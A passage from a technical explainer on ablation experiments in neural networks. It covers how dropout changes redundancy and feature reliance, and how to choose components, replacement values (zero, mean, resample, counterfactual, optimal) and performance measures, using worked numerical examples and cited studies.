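| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 17.9 | 17.9 | 18.3 | 112.8 ± 191.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.8 | 24.7 ± 19.0 |

These neurons came from the step of the multilayer perceptron that expands its input. Removing 1,000 random neurons from the attention layers raised perplexity to 28.3, 28.2 and 14.1 respectively. For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the standard deviation was larger than the average of 112.8. Since perplexity can't fall below 1, a minority of the 100 draws must have caused most of the increase, so hardly any draws were close to the average.

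Qin and colleagues also searched for the neurons whose removal did the most damage. In the same Llama model, removing four neurons together raised perplexity from 17.9 to about 1.6 million, while removing any three of them raised it to no more than 25. Most of the damaging neurons across their models were in the step that compresses the signal again, so the random draws in the table could not have included them.

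In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, removing three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,000. Qin and colleagues counted more than 1.1 billion neurons in the model, so a random set of 1,000 has about a one in a billion billion chance of containing all three. In three models of about this size, they found that removing up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually.

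## Does training with dropout reduce reliance on features?

Training with dropout makes a network less dependent on any one unit, at least when the fraction of units removed is no higher than the dropout rate. There is much less evidence that it reduces dependence on particular features, because a network can also perform well under dropout by storing the same feature in several units.

### The co-adaptation argument

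Srivastava and colleagues argue that during ordinary training, a unit can change in ways that correct the mistakes of particular other units, because the gradient for each weight depends on what all the other units are doing at the time. They call this co-adaptation. Co-adapted units give the right answer together but are of little use separately, and they can fail on new data, where their corrections may no longer match the mistakes.

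The discussion of redundant units included a pair of copied units with weights of 5.5 and −4.5. Suppose both have an activity of 1 and the correct output is 1. The intact pair gives the correct output. Under dropout at a rate of 0.5, with the surviving activities doubled, the output is 2 when both units survive, 11 or −9 when only one does, and 0 when neither does. The average squared error is 50.5. Two units with weights of 0.5 each also give the correct output when intact, but their average squared error under dropout is only 0.5. Dropout training therefore pushes the weights away from the arrangement where one unit has to cancel most of the other's output.

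Srivastava and colleagues compare co-adapted units to conspirators. Ten conspiracies of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one conspiracy of fifty, because the large one fails if a single member is missing. If each unit survives dropout half of the time, a given group of five is complete in 1 of 32 draws, and at least one of ten such groups is complete in 27% of draws. A group of fifty is complete about once in a quadrillion draws. Dropout therefore pushes each unit to be useful alone or with a few others.

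To see how dropout affects the features a network learns, Srivastava and colleagues trained two autoencoders, networks that reconstruct their own input, on handwritten digits. Each had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. They trained one with dropout at a rate of 0.5 and the other without it, then displayed each unit's weights as a picture. Without dropout, the individual units did not seem to detect anything meaningful. With dropout, they seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in different parts of the image. The two networks had similar reconstruction errors on new digits, so they differed in how they spread the reconstruction across their units.

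This visual comparison of the weights supports the co-adaptation argument, but Srivastava and colleagues did not ablate any of the units, so the comparison can't show how much either network relied on a given stroke.

Dropout also made the activities sparser. The average activity of the hidden units fell from about 2.0 to 0.7, and most activities on any given image were close to zero. Ablating a unit by setting it to zero changes nothing on an image where its activity was already zero, so a single unit in such a network can matter a great deal for a few images and still have a small average effect.

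### How far copies protect a network

If a network adapts to dropout by copying its units, as Morcos and colleagues argue it could, it should remain fragile when ablation removes a larger fraction of units than dropout did during training.

The arithmetic is short. If a piece of information sits in k units, each of which can supply it alone, a random loss of a share f of the units removes all k with a probability of about

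fᵏ

With three copies, the probability of losing the information is 2.7% when 30% of the units are lost and 21.6% when 60% are lost. The next table assumes that training produces just enough copies to keep this probability at or below 1% at the dropout rate. The 1% is arbitrary, but any fixed tolerance gives the same pattern.

| Dropout rate in training | Copies needed | Information lost with 60% of units off | With 80% off |
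|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 22% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 13% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3% | 21% |

The probability rises smoothly with f, so copying alone does not explain a sudden collapse in accuracy. A collapse is more likely if each answer needs many separate pieces of information. If an answer needs ten pieces and each has three copies, the chance that all ten survive is

(1 − f³)¹⁰

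which is 99% with a tenth of the units off, 76% with three tenths off and 9% with six tenths off. A network that has memorised its training images plausibly needs more such pieces than one that has learned a general pattern.

Morcos and colleagues tested their argument on networks trained to classify handwritten digits, with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels and others learned fully shuffled labels. The hidden layers had up to 2,048 units, so the networks had room to store copies of the same information. The networks trained for 5,000 passes through the data, compared with 640 in their other digit experiments.

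After training, they ablated units cumulatively in random order. All the networks lost little training accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon began to lose accuracy, and they lost it much faster than those trained on true labels. This is what the copying argument predicts for a network that memorises.

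By contrast, the networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at every dropout rate Morcos and colleagues used, although according to the table above, higher rates should give more protection. Much of their robustness probably came from the task, because a general pattern for recognising digits takes up less of the network. Every network in the comparison used some dropout, so the experiment can't show how much robustness dropout added.

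Dropout made memorising harder. As the dropout rate rose, the networks trained on shuffled labels needed more passes through the data and ended with worse solutions. But a network that memorises despite dropout can still depend on many of its units.

### Batch normalisation

Morcos and colleagues contrast dropout with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input according to its average and spread over the current batch of training examples but does not remove any units. They trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and four without, then ablated feature maps in ten random orders per network. The networks with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to the ablation.

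The feature maps of networks trained with batch normalisation also had lower class selectivity, meaning that they responded less exclusively to one class. However, each map's activity carried more information about the class overall, because it helped to distinguish several classes instead of picking out one. Morcos and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation discourages reliance on single directions, whereas dropout does so only up to the dropout rate used in training.

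The evidence for this contrast between dropout and batch normalisation is indirect. Dropout was tested in fully connected networks on digits and batch normalisation in convolutional networks on photographs, so the task and the network design changed along with the method.

### Does dropout produce copies?

The copying argument describes what a network could do. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, give a reason to expect that training will do something close to it. Their analysis covers a network with a single output, a squared-error loss and dropout in the last hidden layer. Let oⱼ be the contribution of unit j to the output, d the dropout rate and t the target. With the surviving activities rescaled, each contribution is multiplied by a random factor that has a mean of 1 and a variance of d/(1 − d). The expected squared error on one example is then

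(t − Σ oⱼ)² + d/(1 − d) × Σ oⱼ²

The left-hand term is the ordinary error of the intact network. The right-hand term penalises large individual contributions. This penalty explains the result for the co-adapted pair, since 5.5² + 4.5² = 50.5, and why dropout favours network B over network A in the six-unit example, because the squared contributions add up to 10 in A and 4 in B.

The penalty can be lower for units that duplicate each other than for units that specialise. Suppose two units must together produce an output of 2 on each of two training examples. In one solution, each unit handles a different example, contributing 2 on that example and 0 on the other. In another, both units contribute 1 on both examples. The two solutions are equally accurate when no units are dropped, but at a dropout rate of 0.5 the penalty is 8 for the specialised units and 4 for the duplicates.

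Zhang and Xu saw the same tendency in trained networks. They call it condensation, meaning that the input weights of many units line up along a few directions, so the units respond to nearly the same thing. They trained a network with one hidden layer to imitate a target network with a single hidden unit. The input weights of all the trained network's units pointed in only two directions with dropout, but did not line up this way without it. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, dropout also reduced the number of distinct directions relative to the number of units. Training on very small batches, which adds a different kind of randomness, did not produce the effect.

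This seems to conflict with the autoencoder of Srivastava and colleagues, in which different units detected strokes in different places. The difference is probably due to the task, since a wide network needs only one feature to imitate a single unit, while 256 units need many different features to reconstruct a whole image. Zhang and Xu also chose starting weights that ordinary training barely changes, to isolate the effect of dropout, and they note that dropout does not always produce obvious condensation.

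### Redundancy without exact copies

Copying is an expensive way to protect information. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat dropout as noise on a communication channel. If a layer can carry an amount of information C when nothing is lost, and dropout at rate D follows each of N layers, a code without any redundancy retains about

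C × (1 − D)ᴺ

after the last layer. An error-correcting code, which adds just enough redundancy to recover what dropout erases, can carry about

C × (1 − D)

through all of them. At a dropout rate of 0.5 and three layers, these amounts are 12.5% and 50% of C. Copying needs seven units for each piece of information to keep losses below 1% at the same rate, as in the table above, so it can use only about a seventh of the layer's capacity.

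A network can protect information against the loss of a unit without copying it exactly. Suppose three units store the numbers a, b, and a + b. The network can lose any one of them and still recover both numbers. For example, if it loses a, it can subtract b from a + b. Protecting both numbers by copying would take four units. However, the unit storing a + b responds to two features, so it is polysemantic. An experimenter who ablated only the unit storing a could find no effect, even if the network used a for every prediction.

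Marshall and Kirchner show that such codes are possible in principle and report some evidence that training finds codes of this kind. They trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout, and the information about the input did not shrink exponentially from layer to layer, as it would without redundancy. They also trained image autoencoders at several dropout rates and ranked the directions in each layer by how much the activities varied along them. At higher dropout rates, the variation was generally concentrated in fewer directions, which means the units were more redundant. In the later layers, the pattern resembled that of an error-correcting code, although they did not identify the code itself. Random combinations of units also captured more of the input's variation at higher dropout rates, as one would expect if the information is spread across the layer.

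Proca and colleagues measured redundancy more directly, in networks with two hidden layers of ten units each. They separated the information that units carry into redundant information, which several units each provide on their own, and synergistic information, which is available only from several units together. Each network learned one of two tasks. In COPY, the correct output is the first of two input bits. In XOR, the output depends on whether the two bits differ, so neither bit helps alone.

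Proca and colleagues found that dropout at rates of up to 0.5 increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both the COPY and XOR tasks. They then ablated units in order of how synergistic they were. Networks trained with more dropout could lose more of their least synergistic units without harm. The COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their units were gone. The XOR networks failed quickly when they lost their most synergistic units, even after training with dropout.

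In these tasks, unlike most, the experimenter knows which input bits matter, so the results show how dropout affects features as well as units. Dropout reduced the information that the COPY networks took from their input, and Proca and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the second bit, which the task does not need. The XOR networks kept the information from both bits, which they need to solve the task at any dropout rate. In these small networks, dropout seems to have removed an irrelevant feature and kept the necessary ones.

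### Dropout in AlexNet

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of dropout on AlexNet, the much larger network in which they had ablated the bed unit. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. The standard version they trained already used dropout in two of the fully connected layers, so the experiment measures the effect of adding it to one more layer. They added it to the last convolutional layer, conv5, where they dropped a random half of the feature maps in each training batch.

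They then ablated each unit in turn and recorded the largest drop in accuracy this caused on any single class. The table lists the changes.

| Measure | Effect of adding dropout to conv5 |
|---|---|
| Largest class-specific damage from ablating one conv5 unit | Much smaller for all units |
| Number of conv5 units that match a recognisable concept | Much lower |
| Largest class-specific damage from ablating one conv4 unit | Larger |
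| Overall accuracy of the intact network | 2% lower |

Zhou and colleagues interpret the smaller damage in conv5 as a sign that dropout spread information about each class over all the units. The drop in the number of recognisable units fits this interpretation, since a concept spread over many units no longer matches any one of them well. The drop also fits Marshall and Kirchner's account, in which noise discourages a code with one feature per unit.

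The result is harder to reconcile with the autoencoder, whose units became easier to recognise with dropout. But the studies differ in several ways. Without dropout, the autoencoder's units showed no clear features, whereas many of AlexNet's conv5 units already matched objects or parts of objects. Srivastava and colleagues judged pictures of weights by eye, while Zhou and colleagues compared each unit's activity with labelled concepts. The autoencoder also had only one hidden layer, while AlexNet can shift its reliance to other layers.

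The change in conv4, the layer below, is the most important result for anyone planning an ablation. Zhou and colleagues describe it as compensation for the dropout in conv5. Possibly, the conv5 units that now share information about beds all compute it from the same few conv4 units, to which dropout was not applied. The network would then be robust to losing any one of these conv5 units but fragile to losing one of those conv4 units. An experimenter would conclude that dropout had made the network less reliant on individual units if they ablated only conv5 units, and more reliant if they ablated only conv4 units.

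In the same experiment, adding batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers also reduced the class-specific damage from removing single units. The reduction occurred in every layer, though in conv5 it was smaller than with dropout, and accuracy was similar to the standard version's. This is compatible with the results of Morcos and colleagues, because they compared how performance falls as many units are removed, whereas Zhou and colleagues removed one unit at a time.

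### Fewer features

Redundancy takes up space. If each feature occupies more units, the same layer has room for fewer features, unless it packs them more tightly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, looked for this effect with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that learns to rewrite a layer's activities as a combination of a few directions from a long list. They treat each direction as a feature and calculate its share pᵢ of the total activity over many inputs. The number of effective features is

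F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With four equally active features, F is 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6.

Bereska and colleagues trained small networks, with 16 to 128 hidden units, on three parity tasks, which require determining whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. The drop was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones. They suggest that dropout forces each feature to occupy several units, and that the network then discards the less essential features for lack of space.

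Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse, but dropout can change them in opposite directions. It can make units more polysemantic, because features spread over many units and overlap there, while reducing superposition, because the layer stores fewer features in total.

Bereska and colleagues call the finding preliminary and did not test their explanation. Accuracy fell along with the number of features, so some of the networks may have lost features that the task needed. The measure also falls when activity becomes more uneven, as in the example with four features, so a 50% fall in F does not necessarily mean that half the features disappeared. If Bereska and colleagues' explanation is right, however, dropout could increase a network's reliance on the features that remain, because the network would have fewer alternatives when one is missing.

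### Language models

How much of this applies to a language model depends on whether its developers used dropout, which varies between models. Zhang and Xu note that PyTorch, a widely used software library, applies dropout by default when training a transformer, but this default is poor evidence of whether the developers of a large model used it.

Dropout may matter less when training data is plentiful. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same network on between 100 and 50,000 digit images. Dropout didn't help with 100 or 500 examples, because the network could memorise them despite the noise. With more data, the gain grew and then declined as overfitting became less of a problem. Zhang and Xu trained a transformer on only 2,048 examples from a translation dataset, and it reached an accuracy of 49.3% with dropout and 34.7% without it. Developers train large language models on far more text,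 so there is less reason to use dropout against overfitting in them.

*The Hydra Effect* studied a language model trained without dropout and found that later layers still made up for part of what an ablated layer had contributed. Knowing that a model was trained without dropout therefore rules out one cause of redundancy, but doesn't show that its features have no backups.

### Reading ablations of a network trained with dropout

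As the six-unit example showed, ablating one bed unit can change nothing in a network that relies on beds. Dropout makes this more likely because it spreads information over more units. In a network trained with dropout, we should expect ablating one unit to have a weak effect even when the feature is important, so a weak effect is not evidence that the feature is unused.

The same problem affects comparisons between networks. If ablating single units does less damage in a network trained with dropout than in one trained without it, the dropout network may use the feature less, or it may only have spread the feature over more units or shifted its reliance to another layer. None of the experiments above distinguishes these possibilities for an image feature such as a bed, because none completely removes such a feature from matched networks trained with and without dropout.

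To tell whether dropout has reduced a network's reliance on a feature or only changed where the network stores it, the experimenter has to remove the feature from all the units that carry it, in networks trained with and without dropout, and check more than one layer. If accuracy on bedrooms then falls equally in both networks, dropout has not changed how much the network relies on beds. The experimenter also needs to record which layers had dropout and at what rate, because results from AlexNet suggest that the units whose removal does the most damage may be in a neighbouring layer without dropout.

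## Ablating a chosen feature: what to remove and what to put in its place

To test whether a network relies on beds, an experimenter has to choose which part of the network to remove and what value to put in its place. A poor choice of either can make an unimportant unit look vital or an important feature look unused.

### Which part to remove

An experimenter who ablates a single neuron to remove a feature assumes that only that neuron represents it. In network A, two units detected the bed, so ablating one of them did not remove the feature. Ablating a polysemantic neuron causes the opposite problem, because it damages other features too. The advantage of ablating a neuron is that the architecture defines it, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate where it is.

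In a convolutional network, experimenters usually ablate a whole channel, which holds one activation for each location in the image. They assume that the channel responds to a feature, such as a bed, wherever it appears, which is likely because the layer applies the same weights at every location.

An attention head adds a vector to the residual stream at each position in the text. To ablate one head, the experimenter has to replace this output before the layer combines its heads, because a later intervention in the attention block would affect several heads at once. An experimenter who ablates a head to remove a feature assumes that everything the head writes belongs to that feature, which is a strong assumption for such a large component. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and multilayer perceptron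 blocks, but at least 229,376 neurons. Each head or block therefore has to serve many purposes, and Bair and colleagues found a few heads whose removal damaged many unrelated tasks.

If the feature is spread over several units, the experimenter can remove a direction instead. Let x be the list of activities in a layer and v the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The reading along v is x · v, and the experimenter projects the direction out by subtracting that much of it:

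x_new = x − (x · v) v

Suppose two units have activities (4, 3) and the direction v is (0.6, 0.8). The reading is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. Subtracting 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.12, −0.84), whose reading is 0. The second unit now has a negative activity, which a ReLU unit never produces, so the later layers receive a value that never occurred in training. To set the reading to its average m instead of 0, the experimenter adds m v to the result.

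Projection assumes that the feature lies along a single direction and that the experimenter has found it. If the estimated direction is 30 degrees off, a quarter of the feature's component along the true direction remains after the projection (sin² 30° = 0.25). In a transformer, later layers can also write the feature back into the residual stream, so the experimenter may have to project it out after every layer.

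Even a perfectly estimated direction can overlap with other features. In the pentagon network, projecting out feature 3 would damage the other four features as much as ablating unit 1 did in the earlier calculation, because the five directions are evenly spaced. Projecting out any two of the directions would remove everything, since the layer has only two dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder, the additional network that Bereska and colleagues used to count features, lets researchers remove one feature with less damage to the others. It represents a layer's activity as a sum of directions, called latents, each multiplied by its own strength.

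The sum never reproduces the layer's activity exactly. Li and Subramani therefore calculate the leftover error on the intact input and add it back, so that the network behaves as it did before they inserted the autoencoder. They then set one latent's strength to zero and keep the error fixed. If latent k has strength sₖ and direction dₖ, this amounts to

x_new = x − sₖ dₖ

Projection removes everything along a direction, including what overlapping features contribute to it. The autoencoder method subtracts only the amount it attributes to the chosen latent. If features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are both present at strength 1, projecting out feature 3 leaves a reading of 0.35 for feature 1. An autoencoder that had identified both strengths correctly would leave a reading of 1.

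This method assumes that the autoencoder has found the features the network uses. Li and Subramani used published autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B, which failed to reproduce from 6% of the variation on their prompts at the first layer to 53% at a late one. Any part of a feature that the autoencoder fails to reproduce stays in the network after the ablation. Larger autoencoders also tend to split one latent into several more specific ones, so ablating a single latent removes only a fraction of the feature.

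Autoencoders can still give a smaller set of units to ablate. In Gemma 2 2B, sets averaging 226 latents were about as important to their tasks as sets averaging 2,242 neurons.

### What to put in its place

After choosing a part, the experimenter needs a replacement for its activity. In the table, a(x) is the part's activity on the current input x.

| Method | New value | What it removes | What it leaves in |
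|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | All information about the input, and the part's usual contribution | Nothing |
| Mean | Average of a(x′) over a set of inputs x′ | Everything that varies from input to input | The usual contribution |
| Resample | a(x′), for an input x′ drawn at random | The link between the part and the current input | The usual contribution and the usual amount of variation |
| Counterfactual | a(x̃), where x̃ is a version of x altered in one respect | The difference between x and x̃ | Everything that x and x̃ share |
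| Optimal | a*, the constant that gives the lowest loss | Everything that varies from input to input | Whichever constant does the least harm |
| Noise | a(x) + ε, where ε is random with mean 0 | Some of the information, and more of it as the noise grows | The rest |

The methods also differ in how far they push the network off-distribution, into internal states it does not reach on ordinary inputs. The later layers were never trained on such states, so they may produce errors unrelated to losing the feature.

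Zero is far off-distribution for a unit that is always active, but it is a normal value for a ReLU unit that is usually inactive. A unit's mean always lies within its range, but the unit may never take that value. For instance, a unit that only outputs 0 or 10 might have a mean of 5.

The information that mean ablation preserves also depends on which inputs are averaged. A mean over prompts that all ask for a person's name keeps whatever the unit contributes to expecting a name, whereas a mean over general text would mostly remove it. For an image channel, an experimenter can average over the whole picture or separately at each location. Separate averages preserve the channel's usual layout, such as more activity near the floor for a channel that detects beds.

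Resampling always produces a value that the part takes on some real input, but that value can be inconsistent with the activations in the rest of the network. If the current photograph shows a bedroom and the resampled one shows a beach, the bed unit will be inactive while the pillow unit is active.

Counterfactual ablation avoids most of this clash by taking the replacement activity from a closely matched input. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) pair "The keys on the table" (correct next word "are") with "The key on the table" (correct next word "is"). Replacing a neuron's activity on the first prompt with its activity on the second changes the information it carries about grammatical number and keeps nearly everything else.

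The pairs take work to write. Han and colleagues had to exclude pairs whose prompts differed in token count, and Li and Janson point out that some tasks may have no suitable pairs.

Adding noise to a unit's activity can weaken a feature gradually, but it removes all the information only as the noise grows without bound. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the unit's activity, the noisy activity still has a correlation of 0.71 with the original. If the noise's standard deviation is three times as large, the correlation falls to 0.32, but many values then lie outside the unit's range.

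Li and Janson classify zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation as total, and counterfactual and noise ablation as partial because their replacement values still depend on the current input. Partial methods therefore don't meet the earlier definition of ablation, although researchers call both kinds ablation.

### A unit that is usually 5

The choice of value matters most for a unit that is always active but varies little. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a bedroom if the following sum is above 0:

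sum = u + r − 5

Here u is the activity of the unit under test, and r is the combined evidence from all the other units. The value of u is usually 5 and varies between 4 and 6.

| Photograph | u | r | Intact sum | Sum with u = 5 (mean) | Sum with u = 0 (zero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| Bedroom 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Kitchen 1 | 5 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −7 |
| Kitchen 2 | 4 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −6 |

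The intact network classifies all four photographs correctly. With zero ablation, it classifies every photograph as a kitchen, and accuracy falls to 50%. With mean ablation, all four classifications stay correct, and no sum changes by more than 1.

We can compare more methods by their average loss, calculated as in the six-unit example. The counterfactual method pairs bedroom 1 with kitchen 2 and bedroom 2 with kitchen 1. The resample figure is the average over all the values the unit could receive from the four photographs.

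| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.15 |
| Mean ablation | 0.22 |
| Optimal ablation | 0.22 |
| Resample ablation | 0.26 |
| Counterfactual ablation | 0.36 |
| Zero ablation | 1.77 |

Zero ablation raises the loss by 1.61 and mean ablation by 0.07, although both remove the same information about the photograph. Nearly all of the increase under zero ablation comes from losing the constant 5, which the network needs only to offset its bias of −5. A network without this unit and with a bias of 0 would classify the photographs as well as the mean-ablated one.

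Zero ablation correctly shows that this network can't work without the unit, but it is misleading about the feature. If the unit's variation between 4 and 6 reflects the presence of a bed, the network makes little use of this unit's information about the bed, yet zero ablation would suggest that it depends on that information completely.

Resample and counterfactual ablation do more damage than mean ablation here because they sometimes insert activity that favors the wrong answer. For example, counterfactual ablation gives kitchen 2 the bedroom's activity of 6, which raises kitchen 2's sum from −2 to 0.

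### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a part's value can harm a prediction. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the new value itself, either because it makes the network treat the input as a different one or because it conflicts with the remaining activities. An experimenter who wants to know how much the information mattered is interested only in deletion.

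Their method, optimal ablation, reduces spoofing by looking for the least harmful constant. Let g(a) be the average loss when the experimenter fixes the part at the value a on every input. Li and Janson measure this loss against the intact network's own predictions, instead of the correct answers. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a for which g(a) is smallest

No other total ablation can have a lower loss. A total ablation replaces the original value with either a constant or a random value that is independent of the input. If the value is random, the loss is the average of g(a) over the values drawn, which can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). Every total ablation removes all the information the original value carried about the input, so any loss above g(a*) comes from spoofing.

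There is usually no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a task, also starts from the mean. It adjusts the constant for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on a separate set of examples has not improved for 150 steps. The separate set helps detect overfitting, since the constant for a whole attention head contains many numbers and could overfit a small collection of prompts.

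Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name, here "John". They ablated the attention heads and multilayer perceptron blocks one at a time. For the median head or block, the loss from optimal ablation was only a fraction of the loss from the other total ablation methods.

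| Method | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median part) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical part, therefore, the replacement value caused about eight ninths of the damage under zero ablation and about two thirds under mean ablation. The rank correlations measure how closely each method's ranking of the parts by importance matches that of counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson regard as the best of the earlier methods where suitable pairs exist. Zero ablation's ranking differed most. Agreement with counterfactual ablation is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because that method also leaves some information in and can give the network misleading information.

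Optimal ablation can make a part look less important than it is, because the constant is chosen to suit the set of inputs and can carry information about the set as a whole. If 90% of the photographs were bedrooms, for example, the best constant might push every prediction towards "bedroom". A balanced set of inputs reduces this problem.

### When the mean does more harm than zero

Replacing a unit's activation with its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero, unlike in the example of the unit that is usually 5. Morcos and colleagues cumulatively ablated feature maps in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, either setting them to zero or replacing them with their average over the training images, calculated separately for each location in the map. Accuracy fell significantly faster with the averages.

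They don't explain the result, but the distribution of activity in a ReLU network is a plausible cause. Suppose a unit detects beds and has an activity of 10 on one photograph in ten and 0 on the rest. Zero ablation changes its activity only on the photographs with beds. Mean ablation sets its activity to 1 on every photograph, which adds weak evidence of a bed to those without one. Mean-ablating hundreds of such feature maps together gives the later layers weak evidence for many classes at once, which no real photograph would produce.

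If this explanation is right, the difference depends on how the units activate, and the CIFAR-10 result may not hold for other networks. In a language model, an attention head outputs a list of positive and negative numbers, and there is no particular reason to expect its default output to be zero.

### Comparisons in recent language models

Three studies from 2026 each applied more than one method to the same parts of the same language models. They did this to check their main results about how specialised those parts are.

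Han and colleagues chose the 0.1% of neurons most important to one task in Qwen2.5-32B and ablated them while the model performed other tasks. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on different tasks from the same domain.

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
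| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Every method hurt tasks from the neurons' own domain more than tasks from other domains, where scores fell by at most 3.6 points. But counterfactual ablation did roughly two to eight times as much damage as the other two methods. Han and colleagues attribute this to the replacement being "actively misleading", because each neuron receives the activity that goes with the wrong answer.

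The method used to select the neurons may also have contributed, because it estimates the effect of giving each neuron its counterfactual activity and so favours neurons that are sensitive to that replacement. The effects of mean and zero ablation were closer to each other, and neither was consistently more damaging.

Bair and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation on the five attention heads they had found to matter most for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are drops in accuracy in percentage points, with standard deviations over four random samples of the data.

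| Test | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems in mathematics | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 36.3 ± 5.9 |
| Arithmetic | 60.2 ± 4.3 | 55.4 ± 9.4 |
| General language tasks | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |

The differences between the two methods are smaller than the variation between samples. Zero ablation may have had a slight advantage because Bair and colleagues also used it to find the heads.

Li and Subramani made the widest comparison, with five models and six tasks. For each task, they found an important set of parts, ablated it, and measured accuracy on every task. For mean ablation, they averaged over altered versions of the prompts, separately at each position in the text. Across all pairs of tasks, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks, and at 0.86 or 0.80 for neurons, depending on how they selected the neurons.

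Zero and mean ablation also gave similar average scores. Li and Subramani score a set's importance by how much more accuracy the model loses when that set is ablated than when a random set of the same size is ablated, divided by the intact model's accuracy. With one way of selecting neurons, the average score was 0.49 under both methods. With the other, it was 0.50 under zero ablation and 0.45 under mean ablation. The two methods could differ more on individual models. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, the score was 0.49 under zero ablation and 0.36 under mean ablation.

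These results look more reassuring than those from GPT-2 small, where the methods disagreed by large factors. One probable reason is that the three later studies ablated sets of parts chosen for their importance, whereas Li and Janson looked at every head and block. When losing a part's information does little harm, the harm from the replacement value makes up more of the total. Li and Janson also measured a loss, which can change with small shifts in the output that leave the answer correct. None of the three later studies tested optimal ablation, so they show that zero and mean ablation often agree, but not how much spoofing the two have in common.

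### Choosing and reporting a method

The first step is to check the part's ordinary activity, including its average, its range and how often it is 0. For a part that is always active, mean ablation is a sensible default because it removes the variation but keeps the average that later layers were trained with. For a ReLU unit that outputs 0 on most inputs, zero is the more natural replacement. If the experimenter wants to test one specific difference between inputs, such as singular and plural, and can write matched pairs, counterfactual ablation is the most direct test. Optimal ablation takes more computation, but is worth using when effects are small or when the experimenter wants to rank many parts.

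One method is rarely enough. A practical minimum is zero and mean ablation, with a third method if they disagree. The pattern of disagreement is informative:

- If zero does much more harm than the mean, the network probably needs the part's constant contribution more than the information it carries about the input.
- If the mean does much more harm than zero, the average is probably an unusual value for the part, and the experimenter should check whether it adds traces of a feature to inputs that lack it.
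- If resample or counterfactual ablation does much more harm than a constant, part of the effect probably comes from misleading evidence.

When total methods give different losses on the same inputs, the smallest is the best available estimate of the loss caused by deleting the information, because they all delete all of it. It is still an upper limit, since another replacement constant might give a smaller loss. A result that depends only on the largest loss is weak evidence that the network relies on the feature.

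The experimenter should choose the main ablation method before seeing the effects and report the results of the others beside it. The report should also state which inputs the experimenter averaged over to get the mean, whether they calculated it separately for each position or location, and where in the network they inserted the new value. For a direction, it should state how they estimated the direction and at which layers they removed it. For a sparse autoencoder, it should state how much of the layer's activity the autoencoder failed to reproduce and whether they held that error fixed.

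## Choosing what to measure: overall accuracy, accuracy by class and confidence

The same ablation can look harmless or severe depending on the performance measure. In 2018, two groups ablated units that respond mainly to one class of image and drew nearly opposite conclusions. Morcos and colleagues measured the loss over all classes and found that these units were no more important than others. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on each class separately and found that some classes depended heavily on these units.

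### Class selectivity

Class selectivity measures how much more a unit responds to its preferred class than to the others. Morcos and colleagues calculate it by averaging a unit's activity over the test images of each class. For a feature map, they first average over all locations in the image. If μ_max is the average for the class with the highest activity and μ_rest is the average across all the other classes, then

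selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A ReLU unit's activity is never negative, so the index runs from 0, for a unit equally active on every class, to 1, for a unit active on only one. A unit with an average activity of 6 on bedrooms and 1.5 on other scenes has a selectivity of (6 − 1.5) / (6 + 1.5) = 0.6.

The index does not reflect how active the unit is overall. A unit with an average activity of 0.01 on bedrooms and 0 on everything else scores 1, although it can hardly affect the layers above unless their weights are very large.

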